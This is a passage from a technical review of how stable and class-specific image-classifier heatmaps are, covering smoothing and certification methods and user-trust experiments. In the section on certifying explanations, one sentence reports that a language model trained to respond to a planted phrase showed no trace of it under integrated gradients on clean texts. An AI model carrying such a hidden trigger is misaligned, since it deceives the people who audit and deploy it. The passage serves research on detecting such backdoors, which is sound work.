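Even for users who only want to know why the classifier gave its answer, a steadier heatmap may give less information about the particular class. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, measure this trade-off for single pictures. They make a heatmap for every class, rescale each one so that its values add up to 1, and use the heatmaps as the columns of a matrix. They calculate the matrix's *singular values*, which measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions.

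Their measure of *stability* is 1 divided by the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. If $\sigma_1$ is large, the heatmap can contain large positive and negative numbers that mostly cancel, which looks like noise. Their measure of *target sensitivity*, the ability to tell classes apart, is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. Multiplying the two gives a combined score. Three made-up pairs of heatmaps, each with two patches and two classes, show how these measures behave:

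| Heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" | Singular values | Stability | Target sensitivity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 5, 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The second pair is stable but doesn't distinguish the classes, and the third exaggerates the difference between them. For example, if both classes score 1, their margin is 0, but the heatmap for "cat rather than dog" would be (5, −5).

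Stability in this sense is how strongly a heatmap would react to a change in the class scores if the matrix stayed the same, though in reality the matrix can change too. It differs from continuity because it is calculated from a single picture, without comparing neighbouring ones.

Maeß and colleagues tested several methods on 100 digits and 100 ImageNet photographs. One was a version of relevance propagation with a setting $\gamma$ that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the heatmaps were noisy but specific to each class. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the noise disappeared, along with much of the difference between classes. The combined score was highest at $\gamma = 0.04$ for both digits and photographs. SmoothGrad showed a similar trade-off as its noise level rose.

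The best combined scores were low. The score can't exceed the square root of the number of classes, about 31.6 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 3.2 for the ten digits. The methods scored between 1.24 and 1.31 on ImageNet and between 1.00 and 1.18 on digits. A score of 1.31 means that a single pattern, varying only in strength between classes, accounts for 58% of the total squared size of all the heatmaps. At 1.00, SmoothGrad's score on digits, such a pattern accounts for all of it.

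Other tests preferred different settings. Maeß and colleagues compared their score with a deletion test and with *entropy*, which measures how widely a heatmap spreads over the pixels (lower is better):

| Setting | Best combined score | Best on deletion test | Best entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$, ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $\gamma$, digits | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad noise, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
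| SmoothGrad noise, digits | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

They therefore advise caution in generalising from any one test. On ImageNet, the deletion test favoured $\gamma = 0.3$, although heatmaps at that setting distinguished poorly between classes. This can happen because the test tracks only the score of the class being explained. If the pixels that matter for "cat" also matter for "dog", deleting them still lowers the cat score quickly, so a heatmap that would look the same for either class can do well on the test.

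## How explanations are made more continuous, and at what cost

Heatmap instability comes partly from the explanation method and partly from the model, so researchers can smooth the explanation or train a smoother model. They can also compute a guaranteed limit on how much the explanation can change. These approaches differ in their drawbacks and in whether they change the model's confidence.

### Why gradients turn while the output stands still

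Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an almost invisible change to a photograph could give it the heatmap of a different photograph. This worked for six explanation methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001, so changes in confidence could not explain the new heatmaps.

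All pictures with the same output form a surface, much as all points at the same height on a hill form a contour line. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, so neighbouring pictures have almost the same gradient where the surface is almost flat, but the gradient turns sharply where the surface bends sharply, even though the output stays the same.

The earlier function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows this in two dimensions. The inputs with an output of 1.01 form two sides of a square, which meet at the corner (1.01, 1.01). The gradient is (1, 0) on one side and (0, 1) on the other. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are on different sides, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

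For a gradient rescaled to length 1, written $h$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(q)\| \leq |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q) \leq \beta C\, d(p, q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are two nearby pictures with the same output, $d(p, q)$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ belongs to *softplus*, a rounded version of the ReLU:

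$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

Softplus with a small $\beta$ rounds off the ReLU's sharp corner and limits how fast the gradient can change. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound becomes useless.

If the heatmap explains a probability, the softmax adds curvature. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that, per unit change in the input, a one-layer model's gradient changes by at most the activation's maximum curvature times the squared length of the weights. For the toy classifier's "cat" probability, this bound is 0.096 × 5, or 0.48. Image A's local Lipschitz ratio is close to the bound at 0.47, while image B's is only 0.012. The class score has no curvature because it is linear here.

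### Softening the explanation only

Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU with a softplus when computing the heatmap but keep the original network for the prediction, so the decision and the confidence stay the same. In their experiments with VGG-16 on ImageNet, a softplus with $\beta$ of about 1 largely restored the original heatmaps of altered pictures and made new alterations much less effective. Computing a heatmap this way needs only one forward and one backward pass.

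However, the heatmap now explains a slightly different network. The small ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs shows how different it can be:

| Units used for the heatmap | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) | Output at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.01 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 1.07 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.443, 0.438) | (0.438, 0.443) | 1.76 |

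With $\beta = 1$ the gradient barely changes, but it is the gradient of a function that outputs 1.76 where the original outputs 1.01. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the network's internal values, so a $\beta$ that is too low here may be harmless in another network.

SmoothGrad, the older method, averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a single ReLU if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution and the number of copies is infinite. For deep networks, they found only that the maps look similar and are about equally robust. SmoothGrad is slower because it needs a separate pass for each copy, and it typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

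Whether a SmoothGrad heatmap explains the original prediction has a definite answer, because averaging and taking gradients can be done in either order:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The SmoothGrad heatmap equals the gradient of the model's average output over noisy copies of the picture. It therefore gives the exact sensitivity of that average, but only approximates the sensitivity of the output for the picture itself.

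For the toy classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each patch gives these results:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for the picture | 81.8% | 99.75% |
| Average confidence over noisy copies | 77% | 99.5% |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.298, 0.149) | (0.0049, 0.0025) |
| SmoothGrad of the probability | (0.293, 0.147) | (0.0090, 0.0045) |

Averaging hardly affects A's heatmap but makes B's almost twice as strong, because some noisy copies of B fall where the probability is less saturated. The ratio of A's heatmap strength to B's therefore drops from about 60 to about 33, so noise averaging also changes how the heatmap varies with confidence. Yeh and colleagues' finding that moderate smoothing can make explanations more faithful still holds, because they judged faithfulness by larger changes to the picture.

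### Dividing each step of the path differently

Integrated gradients already average over a path, but the gradients along it can still be erratic. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the same straight path and change how each step's rise in output is divided among the pixels. Their method, ERIG, gives pixel $i$

$$\sum_k w_i^{(k)}\big(f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})\big), \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

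Here $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th picture on the path and $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ of that picture. The weights are a softmax of the squared gradients, with a temperature $\tau$ that is separate from the temperature used for calibration. A high $\tau$ spreads each step's rise almost evenly over the pixels, while a low $\tau$ gives most of it to the pixels with the steepest gradients.

The weights at each step add up to 1, so ERIG is complete in the same sense as integrated gradients. Unlike SmoothGrad, ERIG accounts for the original output. It also leaves the model and its confidence unchanged.

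Myana and colleagues split the change in an ERIG heatmap into two parts. One reflects the change in the model's output along the path, and its bound doesn't depend on $\tau$. The other comes from changes in the weights, and its bound is proportional to $1/\tau$. The proof assumes the gradient changes at a limited rate, which isn't true of plain ReLU networks.

They tested ERIG with $\tau = 3$ on ImageNet photographs. Relative instability is Agarwal and colleagues' measure of instability relative to the input, so lower is better. The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as pixels are revealed in order of importance, so higher is better.

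| Network | Relative instability, integrated gradients | Relative instability, ERIG | Insertion score, integrated gradients | Insertion score, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 1.07 | 0.395 | 0.489 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 1.27 | 0.359 | 0.452 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 2.20 | 0.169 | 0.412 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 4.95 | 0.535 | 0.693 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 1.60 | 0.561 | 0.591 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 0.76 | 0.644 | 0.732 |

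By this measure, ERIG is between 4 and 84 times as stable as integrated gradients. Max-sensitivity gives much larger ratios, from about 1,500 to 16,000, but it doesn't correct for the strength of the heatmap. SmoothGrad, with 50 copies, had a lower relative instability than integrated gradients on four of the six networks but the lowest insertion score on all six. Each ERIG step takes at most about 25% longer than a step of integrated gradients.

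Most of the gain in the insertion score comes from squaring the gradients, while the softmax mainly adds stability. An earlier method, IDGI, which weights pixels by squared gradients without the softmax, did about as well on tests that depend only on the ranking of pixels.

That stability has drawbacks that these tests don't show. The softmax never gives a pixel a weight of zero. With $\tau = 3$, ERIG divides image B's cat score of 6 into 4.39 and 1.61, close to the exact shares of 4 and 2. But if the picture had a third patch that had no effect on the classifier's output, that patch would still get 16% of the score, whereas integrated gradients would give it nothing. The weights are also all positive, so on any step that raises the output, every pixel is counted as evidence for the class and none as evidence against it. Spreading the score this way also lowers the relative measure of instability,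 because adding a constant amount to every pixel makes the heatmap larger without making it change more.

Myana and colleagues found that faithfulness and localisation were best at an intermediate temperature. Stability improved sharply as the temperature rose to about 3, then levelled off, while the maps kept getting less noisy as they approached uniformity.

### Training a smoother model

Explanations of a smoother model need less smoothing. Bhusal and colleagues tested two ways to make a model smoother. *Adversarial training* trains the network on pictures that have been altered slightly, within a fixed limit, to make them as hard as possible to classify, so that its answers don't depend on tiny details. *Feature-map smoothing* adds a small block after an early layer. The block blurs each feature's map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the original maps.

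They trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one with both changes on each of three datasets: FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The figures in each cell are in that order. Instability is now measured relative to the class scores instead of the input.

| Pictures | Accuracy (%) | Instability, gradient | Instability, integrated gradients |
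|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the heatmaps less stable by this measure on all three collections. Feature-map smoothing restored some of the stability, but the ordinary network is still the most stable in every row. (Bhusal and colleagues also give 4.16 instead of 4.36 for CIFAR-10, which would put the smoothed network slightly ahead there.) Smoothing with a mean or median filter instead of a Gaussian one beat the ordinary network on ImageNette, with 2.52 and 2.55 for gradients, but not consistently elsewhere.

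When they added noise to the pictures and compared the heatmaps directly, the order reversed, with the ordinary network's heatmaps changing most and the smoothed network's least. Both results can be true, because adversarial training also makes the class scores change less. If the heatmaps change half as much as before and the scores change a third as much, the ratio of heatmap change to score change rises by half.

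The heatmaps of both adversarially trained networks were also sparser, concentrating on fewer pixels. Faithfulness was mostly preserved. In a test that removes the marked pixels, the smoothed network's gradients scored 0.19 on ImageNette, against 0.13 for the ordinary network, though its integrated gradients scored lower on FMNIST, at 0.28 against 0.32.

The main drawback is a loss of accuracy, about 10 percentage points on two datasets and 30 on ImageNette. The new network therefore classifies at least three in ten ImageNette images differently from the original. Its heatmaps explain its own decisions and confidence, so they can't be used to explain the network it replaced.

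### Networks with a known limit on their slope

Adversarial training encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it. A *Lipschitz* network has a known limit $L$ on how fast its class scores can change:

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \leq L\,\|x - x'\|$$

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build such networks. The limit for a whole network is at most the product of the limits for its layers. If no layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, neither can the network, and $L$ is 1. Engineers achieve this by penalising weights that stretch distances, computing the weights with a formula that prevents stretching, or restricting each training step to allowed weights.

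The reward is a guarantee on the decision that takes a single pass to compute. The decision can't change as long as the picture moves by less than

$$\frac{\text{margin over the runner-up}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

For the toy classifier, $L$ is $\sqrt{5}$, which gives a guaranteed distance of 0.47 for image A and 1.90 for image B. The true distances to the boundary are 0.67 and 2.68, so the guarantee holds but underestimates both distances.

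Such a network can report much lower confidence than an ordinary one, even when its decision is harder to overturn. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture for which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to erase that margin. A network with $L = 1$ guarantees that no change shorter than 0.24 will alter its decision, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. If the runner-up were the only other class, softmax would turn these margins into confidences of 99.996% and 58%. A temperature below 1 would raise the lower confidence without affecting the guaranteed distance, so developers have to calibrate these networks before anyone can rely much on their percentages.

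A limit on slope doesn't guarantee a continuous heatmap either. The maximum of two inputs never changes by more than the inputs do, so its $L$ is 1, but its gradient jumps where the two inputs are equal. The limit keeps the gradient from becoming large, but to keep it from changing direction abruptly, its rate of change must also be limited, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem.

Lipschitz networks are hard to train well. Settings that guarantee larger distances reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. More data helps, but doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added only about 5% to the share of pictures classified both correctly and with a guarantee. Transformers' attention layers have no limit on their slope, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

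### Guarantees for individual pixels

Some methods guarantee the heatmap itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do this pixel by pixel, for any explanation method:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture with random noise, using a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.15.
2. Compute a heatmap for each copy.
3. In each heatmap, label the top $K$ percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
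4. Give each pixel the label it has in more than a fraction $\tau = 0.75$ of noisy copies, if a statistical test supports this, and otherwise leave it undecided.

With 99.9% confidence in the statistical sense, the decided pixels then keep their labels for every change to the picture shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the bell curve. More noise or a stricter vote extends the guarantee but leaves more pixels undecided.

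A distance of 0.10 is very small for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, it allows a single value to change by about 25 of 255 levels, or every value to change by about a fifteenth of one level. The noisy copies are much further away, typically at a distance of about 58. So the certified map records which pixels tend to matter across these distant noisy copies, and it is guaranteed not to change if the original picture changes very slightly. The method doesn't change the classifier or its confidence.

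Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet networks. At the pixel level, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no decided pixels, while RISE had the most, followed by relevance propagation. Nearly all methods became more robust when they explained a late layer of the network, but their maps were coarser.

High robustness again did not guarantee a good explanation. At the last layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients had a very high share of decided pixels because their maps were almost the same grid pattern every time. In a test with four photographs in a grid, these maps were no better than chance at locating the right photograph. RISE and relevance propagation had the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. When Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important at the input layer,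 confidence fell most steeply for these two methods.

The procedure takes 100 times as long as computing a single heatmap, which matters most for RISE because each of its heatmaps already needs many masked pictures. It also discards how strongly each pixel is marked. The top $K$ percent of pixels count as important whether the evidence is strong or weak, so a certified map can't fade as confidence falls. Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence, so the tests don't show how it behaves for doubtful predictions.

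Other work certifies a single number for the whole heatmap, such as the overlap between the top pixels before and after a change to the image. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports that an earlier general bound for smoothed outputs was too loose to be meaningful for attributions, and proposes a tighter one for heatmaps averaged over uniform noise. Anani and colleagues object that one number can't show which parts of the map are stable, and that a few unstable pixels can spoil the number for the whole map.

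### Why guarantees on predictions don't cover explanations

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can agree on every test of accuracy, calibration and confidence and still have very different explanations. A model's explanations therefore need to be certified even when it passes all of those tests.

The proof uses an input that is always zero in the test data. Suppose the toy classifier gets a third patch that is black in every test picture, and a second version has the cat score $2x_1 + x_2 + 8x_3$. Both versions give the same confidence for every test picture, so comparing their predictions on those pictures cannot distinguish them, but their gradients are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 8). If the third patch lights up after deployment, the second version will classify almost any picture as a cat. In a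 simulation with a planted weight of 8, Shakhovska and colleagues found that both models passed the same tests, but after deployment one had an accuracy of 0.82 and the other 0.41.

A decomposition such as gradient times input would miss the difference that the gradient reveals, because the third patch is black and so gets zero in both versions. Similarly, when Shakhovska and colleagues studied a language model that had learned to respond to a planted phrase, integrated gradients on texts without the phrase gave no sign of it.

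They propose certifying predictions and explanations separately. For explanations, they suggest measuring how much the explanation changes between sampled neighbours, relative to the change in the input, and using a held-out sample to set an upper limit that new cases will rarely exceed. This statistical guarantee is weaker than Anani and colleagues' because it covers most cases instead of every small change, and it holds only if new inputs resemble the held-out sample.

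Most of their experiments instead measure how far a model's average explanation drifts from a reference. They accept a drift score of up to 0.20, where 0 means no drift. For models that predict which Telegram messages people will forward widely, cutting the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised the drift from 0.13 to 0.33, yet the prediction check still passed. With 2,400 training messages, the prediction check failed after four months, although the explanations hardly drifted. Removing 70% of a model's weights to save computing power also pushed the drift over the limit, to 0.26, before the prediction check failed. These results support checking explanations and predictions separately in principle, but they come mainly from text and tabular data, so they don't show how image heatmaps would behave.

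### A reliability score for common methods

A heatmap may be stable under noise and still change when developers retrain the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* therefore scores several kinds of change on the same scale. Its Explanation Reliability Index is

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a change. A score of 1 means that the explanation never moves. The changes include slight noise, features that duplicate each other's information, successive versions of a model during training, and the passage of time.

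For integrated gradients with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the index was 0.992 under noise, 0.987 between versions of the model and 0.812 under duplication. Measured by $\Delta$, duplication changed the heatmaps about 29 times as much as noise did. Sensitivity to duplication matters for photographs because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. But the test may exaggerate this sensitivity by merging two duplicate features into one and dropping the second feature's share of the explanation. A decomposition that had divided the credit equally between them therefore loses half of it.

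A further comparison on images covered four methods:

| Method | ERI under noise | ERI between model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.87 | 0.77 |

All four were less reliable between versions of a model than under noise, and smoothing over noisy copies does not address differences between versions. The high score for integrated gradients under noise does not necessarily contradict Anani and colleagues' finding that almost none of its pixels could be certified, because the tests differ. The index averages over slight noise, whereas certification used stronger noise and required each pixel to keep its rank. The index also depends on the heatmap's scale, since dividing every value by ten divides $\Delta$ by ten.

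As with other measures of stability, an uninformative explanation can score well on the index. In one test, a constant explanation got a perfect score of 1 for steadiness over time, while gradient times input got 0.21. But when the researchers trained a simple model on the features that each explanation ranked highest, the features from gradient times input accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome, and those from the constant explanation accounted for none.

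## What continuity and confidence do to user trust

Researchers often recommend heatmaps that change little between similar images, partly because they expect people to trust a classifier more when its explanations are stable. They may be right, but there is little direct evidence for this, and more trust is an improvement only if the classifier deserves it. People may also trust a low-confidence prediction too much if its heatmap looks as definite as one for a high-confidence prediction.

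### Three ways to measure trust

Studies of trust measure at least three things. *Stated trust* is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a questionnaire. *Reliance* is how often they follow its answers. *Appropriate reliance* means following its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that trust is usually measured with questionnaires, but it measures reliance instead, which it calls "demonstrated trust". *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) looks at how often people accept a language model's wrong answers, which it calls "false trust".

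These measures can come apart. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 80 of them right, and three users decide which labels to accept:

| User | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Accepts only right labels | 80 | 0 | 80% |

The last two users rely on the classifier equally often and might answer a questionnaire the same way, but only one of them can tell right labels from wrong ones. An explanation that makes users more likely to accept both right and wrong labels makes them more compliant without improving their judgement.

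### The argument for continuity

The usual argument is that a classifier should look dependable to users if its heatmaps stay steady across similar pictures, and arbitrary if they jump. This is based on how people judge experts. If a doctor pointed to the upper lung in one X-ray and to the ribs in an almost identical one, a patient would suspect that the doctor was guessing.

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, writes that unstable explanations can lower trust, particularly when they differ for near-identical inputs. But Sunny's experiment didn't vary stability. It compared four conditions in a loan-approval game that involved no images, and average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with an interactive one. Only 15 people took part and each saw one condition, so there were three or four people per condition.

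The assumption is less explicit in the 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues. They write that explainable AI fosters trust by helping users understand a system, and they list continuity among seven properties that an explanation should have. These two claims do not establish that continuity fosters trust. Their scheme treats continuity as a matter of technical reliability, separate from how people perceive an explanation. They also warn that people tend to trust predictions more readily when an explanation comes with them, often without examining the explanation carefully.

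Bhusal and colleagues similarly list stability among the requirements for a trustworthy heatmap. But users could still distrust a steady heatmap that is trustworthy, or trust an attractive one that isn't.

A direct test of the argument could work like this:

1. Choose pairs of almost identical photographs to which a classifier gives the same class with almost the same confidence.
2. Show one group of people heatmaps that agree within each pair, and another group heatmaps that differ. Keep the photographs, labels and confidences the same for both groups.
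3. Include wrong labels as well as right ones.
4. Ask people how much they trust the classifier, and record which labels they accept.

Matching the confidence is important because continuity, as Huang and colleagues describe it, requires similar explanations only for similar inputs that also have similar confidence. Repeating the test with two classifiers would also help, one whose output is steady under tiny changes to the picture and one whose output isn't. If people lost trust in both equally, abrupt changes in the heatmaps would be a poor guide to which classifier is fragile.

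### The nearest experiments

In an early experiment close to this design, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) varied how explanations developed over time while keeping every prediction the same. They gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course, who followed a program learning to classify black-and-white pictures of 3 by 3 pixels. The correct rule was that a picture is positive if both top corners are white.

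Each student saw three sessions of five rounds. The program was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two, with the same pictures and predictions every time. One session had no explanations. In another, the explanations marked the two pixels that mattered most and settled on the top corners from the fourth round onwards. In the remaining session, they never settled on the corners. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered "yes" to each question:

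| Explanations | Did it learn to classify correctly? | Did it learn the right rule? | Would you like to test it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Settled on the right pixels | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Never settled on the right pixels | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The explanations clearly affected what students believed, even about accuracy, though all three sessions gave them the same evidence about it. Their distrust was also reasonable, since a program that uses the wrong pixels will probably fail on new pictures.

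But the explanations that never settled on the right pixels were both wrong and unstable. Students might have been just as suspicious if the explanations had marked the same wrong pixels in every round. The explanations also changed as the program learned, and users may accept such changes more readily from a program that is still learning than from a finished classifier. The experiment therefore shows that people notice bad explanations, but it doesn't show that they object to discontinuity itself.

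Bhusal and colleagues tested whether people prefer heatmaps from smoother networks. They showed 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision gradient heatmaps for 20 pictures of clothing and everyday objects. Each picture had three heatmaps, one from an ordinary network, one from an adversarially trained network and one from a network with both adversarial training and feature-map smoothing. The students saw these in random order, without knowing which network had produced each one. They rated each heatmap from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification.

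| Network | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The large difference is between the ordinary network and the other two. Smoothing made the heatmaps seem more informative but raised trust by only 0.06 points.

The students compared different networks' heatmaps for the same picture. They never saw similar pictures with conflicting heatmaps, so their ratings can't have been a response to discontinuity. Their comments suggest they responded to how the heatmaps looked. They often called the ordinary network's maps too noisy, and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object.

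The ratings also didn't follow accuracy. The ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate than the others on both collections, yet the students trusted its heatmaps least. The adversarially trained networks resisted deliberate attacks much better. On altered clothing pictures, the one without smoothing was right 68% of the time and the ordinary network 10%. Whether the students trusted the right network therefore depends on which kind of picture it will have to classify, which they can't learn from the heatmaps.

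### Steadier heatmaps for blurred pictures

Debiased-CAM trains a network to give a blurred picture the same heatmap as its clear version. Its user studies come closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Zhang and colleagues ran two online experiments with no blur, weak blur and strong blur.

In the smaller study, 32 people each saw ten pictures. They marked the important areas on a clear version of each picture, then rated three heatmaps from 1 to 10 for how well they represented the label. For blurred pictures, the heatmap from the clear version scored 7.8 on average. Debiased heatmaps scored between 6.0 and 7.2 depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's scored between 3.1 and 5.0.

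In the larger experiment, 155 people saw one heatmap at a time next to a blurred picture and the network's label, and divided their belief among ten possible labels. When the blur was weak, people chose the wrong label 18.2% of the time with ordinary heatmaps and 9.5% with debiased ones. The belief they gave to the true label rose from 75% to 83%.

The heatmaps made no such difference in the other two conditions. Without blur, people were right 99% of the time whichever heatmap they saw. With strong blur, they were right about 80% of the time, and the debiased heatmaps didn't help. People still rated those heatmaps more helpful, at 0.60 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.49 for ordinary ones. Helpfulness ratings are thus a poor substitute for measuring whether heatmaps improve accuracy.

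Some participants explained how a heatmap could mislead them. One wrote that they were "flying a bit blind" with a strongly blurred picture, so they agreed with the network's suggestion. Another thought a misplaced heatmap made a blurry picture clearer, then saw the sharp version and realised the heatmap had marked the wrong spot.

These results support heatmaps that stay on the object, at least when the picture is still partly recognisable. They don't separate the effect of continuity from that of accuracy, because the steadier heatmaps also marked more relevant areas. The published error rates combine the network's right and wrong labels, so they don't show whether a debiased heatmap would make people more likely to accept a wrong label.

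### Explanations and wrong answers

To find out what happens when the system is wrong, researchers have to include its mistakes and count responses to them separately. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) did this with text in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people to classify tweets as offensive or inoffensive, and 286 gave valid answers. Each person classified 15 tweets alone, then did so again while seeing a program's answers.

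The program was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It either gave no explanation, highlighted the four words that mattered most to it, or highlighted four words at random. Each person saw only one of the nine combinations. Average stated trust, where higher means more trust, was as follows:

| Accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
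| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most, and no kind of highlighting raised stated trust at any level of accuracy. The random highlights followed no pattern from one tweet to the next, so they were about as erratic as explanations can be. Compared with faithful highlights, they lowered trust in the program that was 76% accurate but not in the one that was 97% accurate. This is a hint that people tolerate erratic explanations from a system that is nearly always right. But random highlights are also unfaithful, so it isn't clear whether people were reacting to that or to the lack of a pattern.

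Papenmeier and colleagues also recorded when people changed a correct answer to a wrong one because the program disagreed with them. With the 97% program, this happened in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. The group that saw no highlights reported the most trust in the program but followed its mistakes least often.

This gap is based on little data. Each condition had only about 32 people, and a program that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets. The difference between 36% and 6% could reflect the choices of about ten people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the measure as ambiguous and highly variable. At 76% accuracy, the rates were nearly equal, 12% with faithful highlights and 11% with none.

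A medical study by Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, suggests the same. Six radiologists judged 36 lung nodules with the help of a classifier. For a third of the cases, the radiologists saw only the predicted malignancy. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of the edge. For the rest, they saw the scores and example pictures of each feature. The classifier was wrong in half the cases, far more often than in normal use.

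When the classifier was right, the radiologists were about equally confident in it whichever display they saw, and their own diagnoses improved as the explanations got richer. When it was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise with the amount of explanation, and their diagnoses were worst when they saw both the scores and the examples. Five of the six still thought the scores helped them judge malignancy.

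Six radiologists are too few for a firm conclusion, and the explanations weren't heatmaps. The radiologists also saw a single two-dimensional slice instead of their usual three-dimensional scans, so they may have relied on the classifier more than they normally would. Still, the result is worrying because they were specialists, most of whom judged such nodules every day.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

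*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations raised stated trust among 213 people working on an optimisation task, whether the explanations were pictures, rules or text. The effect seems to depend on the task, and neither this result nor Papenmeier and colleagues' opposite one comes from image classification.

Explanations can also help people anticipate mistakes. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), 90 people predicted whether a system would correctly answer questions about photographs. Before each prediction, they saw the photograph and the question, and most groups also saw explanations such as heatmaps or lists of the objects the system focused on.

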